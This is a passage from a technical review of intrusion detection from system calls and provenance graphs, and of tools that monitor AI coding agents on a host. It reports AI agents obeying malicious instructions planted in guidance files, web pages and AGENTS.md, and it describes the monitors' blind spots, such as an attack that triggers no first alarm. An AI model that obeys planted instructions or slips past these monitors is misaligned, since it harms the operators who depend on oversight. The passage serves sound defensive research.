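On a modern machine, the order of calls is less regular than these results suggest. *SoK* (2026), a review of 209 publications on detection from system calls, explains that the operating system shares several processor cores among many programs, so the calls of a whole host almost never repeat in exactly the same order. Recording each process separately, as Hofmeyr and colleagues did, avoids much of this mixing of calls from different programs. *SoK* dates a shift towards counting calls instead of ordering them to around 2015.

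More fundamentally, the method cannot distinguish two runs that make the same calls for different purposes. Hofmeyr and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. In the running example, opening and reading the project's README produces the same two calls as opening and reading the server's list of user accounts.

### The arguments of a call

The file name would separate those two cases. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that examines the arguments of each call and pays no attention to the order of calls. It learns a separate profile for every call that a program makes, using four models:

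- **String length.** The model records the mean *μ* and variance *σ*² of an argument's length in normal runs. For a longer string of length *l*, it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to bound the probability of so large a deviation by *σ*²/(*l* − *μ*)². If normal paths average 30 characters with a variance of 100, a path of 230 characters gets 100/200², or 0.0025.
- **Character frequencies.** Ordinary file names use some characters more than others, in a fairly steady pattern. A string stuffed with machine code or with one repeated character breaks the pattern.
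- **Structure.** The model infers a grammar from normal strings and rejects any string that the grammar cannot produce.
- **Fixed choices.** Some arguments, such as user numbers, take only a few values in normal use. If a web server always switches to the same limited account, a switch to the administrator account is suspicious.

The models can disagree, so the detector needs a way to combine their scores. Adding them up is simple but treats a weak signal like a strong one. Mutz and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability table for each. Their network gives less weight to the character model when a string is very short, because a few letters give little information about character frequencies. When both methods were set to catch every attack, the network raised half as many false alarms as addition.

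They compared their detector with four others on a 1999 dataset from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It caught all 25 attacks on four vulnerable programs and raised 39 false alarms. Forrest's sequence method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms, and a version that ignored the order of the calls also missed three and raised 116. The dataset suits this detector well because all 25 attacks exploited buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside space for, and such attacks tend to leave strange arguments.

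An attack with ordinary-looking arguments would be harder to catch. The detector replaces each run of lower-case letters in a path with a single symbol before passing the path to the structure model. This speeds up learning, but it gives */etc/passwd*, the list of user accounts, the same structure as */var/log*. The model can flag */etc/passwd* only if the program's normal paths have a different structure. Mutz and colleagues suggest running their detector alongside a sequence method, so that an intruder has to evade both.

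### Learning from normal runs alone

The sequence and argument detectors learn only from normal behaviour, which is called one-class learning. This suits an operator who has plenty of normal telemetry and few recorded attacks. Detectors that also train on attacks can become very good at recognising those attacks, but *SoK* notes that some of them struggle with new ones. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues warn that one-class learning can miss an attack if the training data varies widely, because the attack may blend in with the normal variation. This is a serious concern for an AI agent.

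Newer one-class detectors use neural networks to find useful features, so people don't have to choose them. *LIGHT-HIDS* (Gungor, Kale and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to be small enough for devices with little computing power. The detector keeps the order of the calls, discards process numbers and timestamps, and gives each kind of call a number. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns, then turns each sequence of numbers into a short vector.

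They trained the network with a method called Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), which tries to fit the vectors for normal sequences inside a small sphere. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, the usual objective for learning the sphere's radius and the network together is

$$\min_{R,\,W}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0,\; \lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\right)$$

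Here *φ* is the network with weights *W*, *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* normal sequences, *c* is the centre of the sphere and *R* is its radius. The first term favours a small sphere. The second penalises each normal sequence outside it, and *ν* controls the size of that penalty. Ideally, abnormal sequences, which are not used in training, will fall outside the sphere.

LIGHT-HIDS computes its final score with an Isolation Forest rather than from each vector's distance to the centre. The forest is a set of decision trees that split the data at random, and a vector that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest gets a high score. Gungor and colleagues set the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of a separate set of normal sequences.

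The researchers tested LIGHT-HIDS on two parts of the Leipzig Intrusion Detection Data Set (LID-DS), one with password-guessing attacks and the other with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real and reach 1 for a perfect detector. LIGHT-HIDS scored 0.973 on password guessing and 0.766 on SQL injection. The best rival methods scored 0.958 and 0.735, so the improvement was small. LIGHT-HIDS's own score dropped much more from password guessing to SQL injection, which casts some doubt on the researchers' suggestion that their results are likely to generalise to other kinds of attack.

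The claimed speed-up of up to 75 times is correct, but it comes from the most favourable comparison. In the SQL injection test on a server processor, LIGHT-HIDS took 0.030 seconds and the slowest of the leading rivals took 2.248. Another neural network, an LSTM, took 0.113 seconds, so LIGHT-HIDS was 3.8 times faster. On a small NVIDIA computer of the kind the detector is meant for, LIGHT-HIDS was 37 times faster than the slowest rival but only 1.7 times faster than the quickest. Even the smaller gains would help a remote analyser that handles telemetry from hundreds of hosts.

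### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records how different processes used the same files, which is hard to see in the sequence of system calls from one process. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the system calls that link them. If one process downloads a script and another runs it an hour later, both are connected to the script's node, even though thousands of unrelated events lie between them in the log.

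Researchers have built many detectors that learn what a normal graph looks like, and they often report near-perfect results. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems in a common framework and concluded that none was ready for practical use. They list nine shortcomings, several of which concern the tests more than the detectors. Researchers had tuned their own systems carefully but left rival ones untuned, and some had trained part of a system on the test data. Results also varied widely between runs with identical settings.

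The choice of labels also made a large difference. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that some earlier studies counted every node within two steps of an attack as malicious, while others counted every descendant of a compromised process. Under these rules, a detector gets credit for flagging thousands of harmless files and processes that were merely connected to the attack. When the researchers checked the datasets by hand, they found between 41 and 123 nodes that belonged to the attacks. An analyst given the longer list would have to search it for those few nodes.

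Velox, a small neural network, converts the file path, command line or network address at each end of an edge into numbers that reflect similarities between names. It then predicts which type of system call connects the two nodes. The worse the prediction, the higher the anomaly score. Unlike many rivals, Velox does not use graph neural networks to combine information from neighbouring nodes. Bilot and colleagues found that, surprisingly, a simple network of this kind matched or beat the best systems on five of seven datasets from DARPA, the American military's research agency, while running faster and using less memory.

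This is good evidence that many published designs are more complicated than those datasets require, but weaker evidence that names are enough on a live host. Bilot and Pasquier ask whether the attacks in the datasets are too easy to spot. Velox would have much less evidence of an attack that used only ordinary programs and familiar file names.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after its effect is observed. Stefan Axelsson drew attention to the problem in intrusion detection in 1999.

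Suppose the analyser judges a million windows a day, of which 20 belong to an attack. It raises an alarm for 99% of the malicious windows and for 0.1% of the harmless ones. Let *M* mean that a window is malicious and *A* that it sets off an alarm. Then

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

$$= \frac{0.99 \times 0.00002}{0.99 \times 0.00002 + 0.001 \times 0.99998} \approx 0.019$$

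On an average day, about 20 true alarms sit among 1,000 false ones, so under 2% of alarms are real. Better detection hardly helps. If the analyser caught every malicious window, the share would still be under 2%, because the harmless windows outnumber the malicious ones by about 50,000 to one. Only a much lower false-alarm rate makes a difference:

| Harmless windows that raise an alarm | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
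|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Each system call after the first few completes a new window, so a server that makes 20,000 system calls a second would produce a million windows in under a minute.

Published detectors vary widely in how many false alarms they raise. Mutz and colleagues trained their detector for two days, then tested it for five on their own group's mail server. It raised 15 false alarms in 496,255 calls (0.003%), or three a day, which one person could easily check. LIGHT-HIDS sets its threshold on the assumption that normal scores follow a bell curve. If they do, about 2.3% of normal sequences will exceed it. A million normal sequences a day would then produce about 23,000 false alarms, so an operator would have to raise the threshold and accept more missed attacks.

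### When correlating alarms helps

Hofmeyr and colleagues found that the new windows in an attack tend to occur in clumps, and Mutz and colleagues found that one attack often sets off a series of alarms. So the analyser can group alarms by process and report to the analyst only the processes that have several.

In the example above, suppose the million windows come from 10,000 process runs of 100 windows each, with the 20 malicious windows split evenly between two runs. The analyser now reports a run only if at least three of its windows trigger an alarm. If false alarms occur at random, the chance that a harmless run reaches three is about 0.00015, so the analyser will report one or two harmless runs a day. It will almost certainly report both malicious runs, so more than half of the runs it reports will be malicious.

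But false alarms cluster. In the worked example with *k* = 3, a single changed call produced three new windows because three windows contained it, and that would be enough to pass the new test. With windows of ten calls, a single unfamiliar call can affect ten. If the 1,000 false alarms arrive in bursts of ten, each in a different run, the analyser reports 100 harmless runs and two malicious ones. The analyst has about a tenth as much to read, but the share of real reports is back to 2%.

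Counting separate unusual calls instead of overlapping windows would remove some of these bursts. Others would remain, since a new version of a program may make many unfamiliar calls. Comparing hosts can help trace these bursts to an update, although an update that an attacker tampered with would produce the same pattern.

Grouping also fails when an attack leaves too few traces. The attack run that Hofmeyr and colleagues scored at 0.2 had few new windows, and none was very far from normal. For the printing program, they later used a threshold equivalent to 0.4, which would have missed that run. An attacker who spreads a few odd calls across several processes could also stay below a per-process limit.

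Another way to correlate is to require two detectors to agree. If each catches 99% of malicious windows and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and if their errors are independent, both will flag 98% of the malicious windows and only one harmless window a day. About 95% of the joint alarms would be real. However, independence is a strong assumption. Two detectors whose baselines were recorded in the same fortnight will probably both flag software added afterwards, and in the worst case all 1,000 daily false alarms remain. The rule also discards any attack that only one detector can catch, such as one with unusual arguments but an ordinary order of calls.

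Hofmeyr and colleagues analyse the opposite rule, in which an alarm from any one detector is enough. If *L* independent detectors each miss an attack with probability *p*, the chance that all of them miss it is only *p<sup>L</sup>*, but their false alarms add up. Three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%, but raise about three times as many false alarms as one. This rule makes sense when missing an attack would be disastrous and the operator can check many alarms.

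Provenance graphs let the analyser group alarms by cause, even alarms that are hours apart or belong to different processes. Orthrus, a detector that Bilot and Pasquier describe, flags suspicious nodes and then follows the graph to reconstruct the likely path of the attack. The analyst receives a short summary graph instead of a list of alarms. In tests on DARPA data, Orthrus found at least one node of every attack and raised fewer false alarms than five other systems. Reconstruction depends on the first alarms, so an attack that triggers none will not appear in any summary.

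### What benchmark datasets can show

Researchers usually test detectors on recorded data, because few operators would let them attack a working server. ADFA-LD, from the Australian Defence Force Academy, is one of the most common datasets. It contains system-call traces from a Linux machine, some from normal use and some from attacks. The traces include the order of the calls but not their arguments.

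That makes ADFA-LD useful for comparing sequence methods under equal conditions. *SoK* compared 18 published methods this way, on ADFA-LD and a second dataset, NGIDS-DS. ADFA-LD cannot be used to test an argument model, and it lacks the file names and connections needed for a provenance graph. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same data. *SoK* discusses an earlier comparison of 17 detectors on ADFA-LD that relied on figures from the original papers, which used different measures and may have divided the data differently.

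Test sets usually contain a far larger share of attacks than a live host does. Suppose a test set has one attack sequence for every ten normal ones. If a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal sequences, 99% of its alarms will be correct. With the same error rates on the live host in the earlier example, fewer than 2% would be correct. F1 scores also depend on the share of attacks in the data, so a high F1 score on a benchmark is a poor guide to an analyst's daily workload. The separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms are more useful, provided the normal data is realistic.

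Test datasets are often a poor measure of how well an analyser tells abnormal behaviour from normal. The normal activity in the Lincoln Laboratory data was so uniform that Mutz and colleagues' detector became oversensitive and raised false alarms on harmless calls with unfamiliar arguments. Many of the attacks listed in that dataset were network scans, which left no trace in the system-call logs. Bilot and Pasquier cite research showing that the DARPA provenance datasets have artificial background activity and unusually conspicuous attacks, both of which make detection look easier than it is.

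A recording also covers a limited period, so it cannot show how a detector handles software updates or new kinds of workload unless those changes occurred while the researchers were recording. None of the datasets above was designed to represent AI agents, so a good score on them is only weak evidence that a detector would work well on a server where a coding agent runs.

Tests on live hosts have the opposite weakness. The mail-server trial by Mutz and colleagues gives a believable false-alarm rate for that server, but it included no attacks, so it can't show how many the detector would miss. An operator can get some evidence about both false alarms and missed attacks by running a detector on its own servers for a few weeks without acting on the alarms, and staging attacks on an isolated copy. The share of alarms that are real will still be uncertain, because it depends on how often genuine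 attacks occur, which most operators can only guess.

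## How are an agent's instructions linked to what happens on the host?

After an alarm, an analyst has to work out why the unusual event happened. With an AI agent, much of the answer may be in the text of the developer's request and the model's tool calls. The hard part is connecting that text to the right processes and files. Researchers call the gap between low-level events and their purpose the "semantic gap."

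In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to find invented entries in a bibliography. At one point the agent ran a few lines of Python, which the harness logged as a single action. On the host, those lines opened 35 connections to Crossref, a public register of academic publications, to look up seven titles. The kernel's records of those connections would not include the agent's task.

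Some actions are bad whatever their purpose, and a monitor can catch those without seeing the agent's instructions. Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the guidance files that an agent reads, then checked its system calls against fixed rules, such as a ban on opening private keys. The agent carried out the hidden action in 18 of 25 runs. The rules caught 14 of those 18 and raised no false alarms. In the four they missed, a script had added an outside address to the settings of Git, the version-tracking program. Adding an address is normal in many tasks, so an analyst would need the developer's request to judge whether it belonged there. The address would also do no harm until somebody sent code to it, perhaps days later and from a different program, so a useful link between instructions and events has to last at least that long.

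A harmless example is enough to compare the ways of linking an agent's instructions to what happens on the host. At 14:00, a developer asks the coding agent on the company server for a nightly backup. The agent writes a script, *backup.sh*, adds a line to the server's schedule and exits. At 02:00, cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled jobs, starts the script. Anyone who notices a process copying the whole project should be able to trace it to the developer's request.

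### Matching by ancestry, time and text

AgentSight, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues built, separately collects the text exchanged with the model and the events on the host, then matches them. A harness usually encrypts its traffic with the model's provider through a library such as OpenSSL. It passes outgoing messages to the SSL_write function for encryption and receives decrypted messages from SSL_read. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to both functions and copies the text while it is readable. Model output arrives in many small pieces, so an ordinary program on the host joins them into complete messages. Other probes record events such as process starts, file opens and network connections, and discard any that don't come from the harness or its descendants.

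The copied text includes the prompt and the tool call, but not always the model's reasoning, because some providers encrypt the reasoning itself before sending it. The method also depends on finding the two functions. Zheng and colleagues explain in AgentSight's documentation that Claude Code and programs built on Node.js carry the encryption library inside their own executable file, so the sensor has to find that file first. AgentSight does this automatically when it launches the agent. It cannot capture the traffic of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through eBPF, so it reads the session files that Cursor writes, which are the kind of self-reported log AgentSight was meant to replace.

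AgentSight uses process ancestry, timing and text to link a model's response to events on the host. It builds a tree of processes, so it can trace a Python interpreter back through a shell to the harness. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response. It also compares file names, addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of later system calls.

Zheng and colleagues' claim that these signals together definitively establish cause seems too strong. A test suite may run for minutes, far beyond the time window, and two tool calls that run at once descend from the same harness. A match on a distinctive file name is good evidence, but many commands contain nothing distinctive.

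Matching makes the record much shorter. In the test where a web page told an agent to send away the server's list of user accounts, AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37 for the second language model to read. The size of the merged trace depends heavily on the work. When six coding agents worked together on one repository, 3,153 events remained after merging, and these showed that some of the agents were delaying each other over locked files. Zheng and colleagues did not count wrong or missing links in either case, so the accuracy of the merged traces is unknown.

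The backup script should be easy to match at 14:00, because the model's response contains the name *backup.sh* and a descendant of the harness writes a file of that name moments later. At 02:00 the script runs as a child of cron, so the filter discards its events and the link is lost. A wider filter would not help much, because the twelve-hour gap is 86,400 times the longest time window. Only the file name would be left to match. Bao and colleagues argue that similar text can suggest that two files are the same but cannot prove it. Another team's *backup.sh* would match, and the agent's own script would be missed if somebody had renamed it.

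### Marks that stay on files

The script itself exists for the whole twelve hours, so a sensor could attach the link to the file. Agent-Warden, the system of Cui and colleagues, does this by marking everything that the agent's activity may have influenced. It starts with a mark on the agent's own process and spreads it by four rules:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a different program.
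- When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark. The mark is attached to the inode, the kernel's record of a file, so it survives a change of name.
- When an unmarked process reads data from a marked file, the process receives the mark.
- When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark. This keeps short-lived helper processes from breaking the chain.

Cui and colleagues write the rules as an operation on a row of ones and zeros. The row *τ* has one place for every process and file, with a 1 for each marked one. Each event has a matrix *C*, which contains a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. For a write, the source is the process and the destination is the file, and for a read it is the other way round. The new marks are

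$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with ones and zeros and ∨ means that a place holds 1 if either side does.

With just three places (the agent's process, the script, and the shell that runs the script at night), *τ* starts as (1, 0, 0). When the agent writes the script, *C* has its 1 in the first row and second column. The product is (0, 1, 0), and *τ* becomes (1, 1, 0). When the shell reads the script at 02:00, *C* has its 1 in the second row and third column, and *τ* becomes (1, 1, 1). The shell is marked even though the agent's process ended twelve hours earlier, because the last step uses only the mark on the script.

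In practice, each event involves one source and one destination, so a probe looks up one mark and sets another instead of multiplying matrices. Cui and colleagues built two versions of the sensor, which store the marks in different places. One uses a hash table, with the process number as the key for each process. Linux reuses process numbers, so the sensor must delete each entry when its process ends, or a new, unrelated process could inherit the mark. The other version uses a feature of newer kernels to attach the mark directly to the kernel's own record of the process or file. When the kernel discards that record, it discards the mark too.

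That convenience is a weakness for the backup script, because the kernel may drop an inode's record when memory runs short, even though the file is still on disk. A busy afternoon or a midnight restart could therefore erase the mark before cron runs the job. In the test by Cui and colleagues, an independent program picked up the agent's file tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended, so a gap of twelve hours remains untested. They suggest storing marks on disk in extended attributes, small named fields that a file system keeps with each file, though this takes extra work.

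Both versions reproduced every expected link in all 30 runs on each of two machines. The workload was a fixed script designed to produce exactly that chain, so the result is good evidence that the rules work as written, but it does not show how often a mark would be right or wrong in everyday use. Agent-Warden misses data that moves through pipes, sockets or memory-mapped files. If the agent had written a compiled backup program instead of a script, the published rules might lose track of it, because such a program can start without an ordinary read.

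Even if the mark lasts overnight, the analyst can use it to trace the backup job only as far as the agent. The developer may have made forty requests that day, and the mark is the same for all of them, so the analyst can't tell from it which request led to the job.

### A label for each request

AgentLoupe, from Bao and colleagues, replaces the single mark with a numbered label for each new prompt. Like AgentSight, it copies messages at the encryption library. Its probe identifies each message as a prompt or a response by keywords that appear near the start, so it doesn't need to hold the whole text. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe assigns the next number to the thread that sent it.

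The number then spreads much as Agent-Warden's mark does. Child processes inherit it, and when a process with the number writes to a file, the file gets it too. Any process that opens the file or runs it as a program then gets the number. AgentLoupe also attaches the number to network connections, so a process that receives data through a labelled connection gets it as well. Every record already has its number when it leaves the kernel, so the analyser can group records by number instead of guessing from their timing.

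Suppose the request for a nightly backup is numbered 17. The agent gives that number to the script and the schedule when it writes them. At 02:00, the shell that runs *backup.sh* and the copies it makes also have number 17. The analyst looks up the number and, within a minute, traces the activity to the developer's request. A restart before 02:00 would presumably erase the label here too, because AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps in the kernel's memory.

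Bao and colleagues tested a malicious version of this example, in which the scheduled job opened a remote-control connection. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and traced the connection to the prompt that led to it. In another test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing guidance that coding agents read when they start. A later session carried out the instruction after a user made an ordinary request. The label on the file linked the two sessions, although neither descended from the other.

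A language model then rated both cases at the highest threat level, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Those scores are the model's own estimates, and two staged attacks are far too few to check them. The tests do show that the labels can persist across a change of process or session. The two systems that link events only by ancestry or time could not make those connections, however good the language model reading their traces.

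AgentLoupe passes a label to a process as soon as it opens a file, while Agent-Warden waits until the process has successfully read some data. This affects accuracy, because a program that opens a file only to check that it exists would receive AgentLoupe's label without reading the contents. Tracking opens probably takes less computation than tracking reads, since a program may open a file once and read from it thousands of times.

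### When too many processes carry the mark

The rules that save the link to the backup script also create links that mean very little. For example, cron loads schedules into memory, picks up any changes and starts the jobs itself, according to *cron(8)*, the manual page for a common version of it (Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, 2013). Cron will have read a marked file within about a minute of the agent's edit. Under the basic rules of both systems, it then carries the mark and passes it to every job it starts. As a result, the server's routine clean-up and another team's nightly report would both look like consequences of the developer's request.

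Agent-Warden's rule for when a process ends can spread the mark more widely. If a process outlives its parent, Linux gives it a new parent, often systemd, the program that starts most services on the machine. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the mark may then go to systemd instead of the process that started the work. Under their inheritance rule, every service that systemd launches afterwards would also carry the mark.

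Shared files have a similar effect. Suppose that the coding agent corrects one line in a settings file, and that 50 processes read the file over the next hour. All 50 now carry the mark. If each writes to four other files, 200 more files carry it, and if three further processes read each of those, another 600 processes do. The graph has grown from a single write to 851 edges:

$$1 + 50 + 200 + 600 = 851$$

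*A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers of security products wanted provenance graphs of about 10 to 100 edges. The 50 readers alone fit within that range, but one more step takes the graph well past 100 edges.

Each mark in this example is correct under the rules, since each process did read a marked file. But a mark doesn't mean that the agent's correction changed what the process did. Perhaps two of the 50 programs use the corrected line, and the other 48 would have behaved the same without it.

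Security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents and called it dependence explosion. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar) gives the example of the file where the bash shell stores past commands. Every shell reads and writes this file, so each new shell appears to depend on all the earlier ones. Long-running programs such as web browsers and mail readers cause the same problem, because everything they write appears to depend on everything they have read.

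AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels mainly by starting a new one for each prompt. If an agent has read a guidance file with label 9 and then receives a new request, its later actions might get label 18, and a separate record links 18 to 9. Other checks stop an older label from replacing a newer one and stop labels from crossing between sessions. The sensor still records each transfer it blocks. These measures should keep an agent's own requests apart, but they do little to limit the spread to the 50 ordinary programs that read the settings file, because those programs never send a prompt.

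Operators can also set AgentLoupe's labels to expire, or exclude noisy sources. Both choices can break a genuine link. If labels on files expired after six hours, the backup script would have lost its label by 02:00. Excluding cron would be safer, because the shell could still pick up the label from the script.

Hossain and colleagues reduce the strength of a mark gradually instead of switching it off. Their system, MORSE, gives each process and file an integrity score between 0 and 1, where anything below 0.5 is suspicious. A normal process that reads a file with a score of 0.2 drops to 0.2 itself. From then on, its score *s* moves back towards 0.75 at regular intervals:

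$$s_{\text{new}} = d\,s + (1-d)\times 0.75$$

If *d* is 0.5, for example, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.475 after one interval and to about 0.61 after two, at which point the process is no longer considered suspicious. The score rises over time on the assumption that a program hijacked by bad input will usually misbehave soon afterwards.

MORSE also weakens the mark each time a normal process passes it on to an existing file. If each step weakens it by 0.2, a process with a score of 0.2 lowers the file's score to 0.4 instead of 0.2. The next process in the chain lowers its output's score only to 0.6, and the trail ends there. MORSE doesn't weaken the mark this way for processes whose own code is suspicious. On data from two exercises in which hired attackers broke into test systems, these measures cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten and made the graphs 35 times smaller. Hossain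 and colleagues report losing no significant attacker activity.

This approach would suit the backup example well. Only processes' scores recover, so the script would still have its low score at 02:00 and would pass it to the shell. Cron's score would have recovered hours earlier, so the unrelated jobs would start with normal scores. The assumption about timing could fail, because a long-running program might hold an agent's instruction in memory and act on it a week later, when its score would be back to normal. Hossain and colleagues designed the scores for human intruders, so somebody would need to test them on agents before relying on them.

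### What the overhead figures show

All three systems look cheap, at least in the published tests.

| System | Workload | Repetitions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | An agent studying a repository, writing code and compiling a project | 3 for each task, with and without the sensor | 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% |
| Agent-Warden | A script that starts processes and reads, writes and renames files, with no model involved | 90 rounds | 0.2% to 1.1% on a desktop processor, 3.5% on a small ARM processor |
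| AgentLoupe | An agent studying a repository, writing code and compiling a project | 5 for each task and set-up | 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% |

The tools' designs explain part of the difference. AgentSight does little for each file operation, so it should add little time to a compilation, which opens many files but rarely contacts the model. AgentLoupe has to update labels as processes start and files change. Bao and colleagues measured AgentLoupe's overhead with labelling switched off, and found 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1% on the same three tasks. Labelling therefore accounts for most of the extra time in the compilation.

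Agent-Warden's low overhead doesn't show that its marks add less overhead than AgentLoupe's labels, because Agent-Warden doesn't copy model traffic and Cui and colleagues tested it with a different workload on different machines. They also compared two versions of Agent-Warden, one that attaches marks to kernel records and one that keeps them in a hash table. Attaching marks to kernel records simplifies clean-up, but it didn't make the sensor faster in these tests. That version took the same time as the hash table on the ARM processor and slightly longer on the desktop.

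The −0.1% overhead must be due to chance, because a sensor cannot make a compilation faster, and other small differences in the table may be due to chance too. Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own machine and found overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on three tasks, compared with the 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% reported by its developers, Zheng and colleagues. The tasks and machines were not identical, but the overhead was about half as large for writing code and about four times as large for compiling. Zheng and colleagues describe their overhead as below 3%, which is true of the average but of only one of the three tasks.

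AI agents are awkward to time because they do not repeat themselves. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, gave an agent the same programming task three times. It took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions. The average is 294 seconds, and the standard deviation *σ* is about 95. A sensor with an overhead of 3% would add a difference *δ* of about 9 seconds, which such variation would easily hide. A common rule of thumb for detecting a difference four times out of five gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

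$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 16\left(\frac{95}{9}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}800$$

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and other tasks may vary less. But AgentSight's developers made three runs in each condition and AgentLoupe's made five, far too few to detect a difference of a few per cent.

In a larger test, times also varied too much between runs to isolate the effect of monitoring. Bühler and colleagues timed twelve combinations of model and task, running each ten times with their monitoring tools and ten times without. The typical time was lower with monitoring in eight of the twelve. In one case it fell from 265 seconds to 185, a drop that no sensor could have caused. The standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median, and the researchers calculated that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs in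 each condition.

They found no statistically significant overhead from their tools, but ten runs could have revealed only a large slowdown. Still, a developer waiting for an agent to finish is unlikely to notice the sensor, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and its host is often nearly idle while it waits. This was true even though some of the runs used auditd, which can make a busy program several times slower.

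Tests whose results vary less between runs would give a better estimate of the sensor's load. The compilation results are probably the most reliable of those from AgentSight and AgentLoupe, because the model influences them least. An operator could remove the model's influence entirely by recording the commands from one agent session and replaying them with the sensor on and off. A few dozen repetitions might then be enough. Anyone planning to run many agents on one server should test them all at once, because a load that goes unnoticed while one agent waits could matter when twenty are busy.

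Whether the links are right matters more than a few per cent of running time. Bao and colleagues state that nobody has yet measured how often AgentLoupe's labels connect unrelated events or miss related ones. They call for tests on chains of events whose true causes are known. One such test could use the settings file: a researcher would run the 50 programs with and without the agent's correction and compare what they do. If only two behave differently, 48 of the 50 labels point to an influence that had no effect.

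## Can normal behaviour be defined for an AI agent?

Hofmeyr and colleagues' sequence method worked because a mail server makes the same few system calls over and over. A coding agent writes and runs new code for each task, so a command that isn't in the baseline is often the right one. When most tasks involve some unusual behaviour, such behaviour is only weak evidence of trouble.

Suppose the failing test on the company server involves dates, and the agent installs a date-handling package it has never used before. On the host, a package manager contacts a public registry, downloads an archive, writes a few hundred files and may run a script written by the package's author. Developers do this all the time. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a test of software that finds unapproved AI agents on company machines, includes installing a package with such a script among its harmless workloads. A malicious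 package would produce the same events until its script did something else.

### Novelty, drift and copies of one model

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how well detectors work on new tasks. The data covered 80 tasks, such as managing files and querying databases, with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. One detector used the names of the tools, the length of each response and a short code computed from the arguments. When the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. When every test task was new, the AUROC fell to 0.64. Much of the detector's performance therefore depended on having seen the tasks in training.

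Including the text of the arguments and responses improved detection a great deal. With it, the same kind of detector scored 0.89 on new tasks, and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975. These scores may be too high, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models while the attacks all targeted one, so a detector could do well partly by recognising the model. Zavrak also cites a detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

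Even a good baseline goes out of date as the agent's behaviour changes, which is called drift. This can happen overnight if the provider updates the model or a developer changes the tools. For example, the old model might have run one test file at a time, while the new one copies the whole repository to a temporary folder and runs all the tests. The analyser would then raise alarms on every server.

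The operator could retrain the baseline at once, but any attack that began that morning would then count as normal. Combining the old and new behaviour in one baseline could weaken detection, as mixing workloads did for Canzanese and colleagues. It would be safer to run a fixed set of tasks on the new version before deploying it, and to keep a separate baseline for each combination of model and harness. That requires control over when the model changes, which customers of a hosted model may not have.

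Copies of one model also tend to change together, which weakens comparisons between hosts. Suppose each of the company's 200 agents has a 1% chance of running some unfamiliar program on a given day. If the agents were independent, about two would run it on an average day, and 20 or more would do so on fewer than one day in a trillion. If 20 do run it, they almost certainly share a cause. That cause might be a model update or a web page with hidden instructions that all 20 agents read, and an analyst can't tell which from the number of agents alone.

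When all 200 agents change at once, each looks normal beside the others. The analyser therefore needs to compare each agent with its own past as well as with its peers. It could report a sudden company-wide change as one event for a person to investigate, which would be easier to handle than 200 separate alarms.

### A baseline for each workflow

An agent with one narrow job may repeat itself enough for a baseline to work. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built such baselines from tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools records. One of their agents works for a clinic. It reads a patient's symptoms, finds suitable departments and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis learns what is normal for this agent in three steps, then checks new runs:

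1. **Arrange the tools in levels.** Each tool starts at a level set by its earliest position in any normal run. The tool that lists symptom keywords comes first, and the one that recommends departments comes second. Some runs fetch the orthopaedic checklist before the psychiatric one and others do the reverse, so those two tools end up on the same level, where their order doesn't matter. Moving one tool can affect others, so the algorithm repeats until no level changes.
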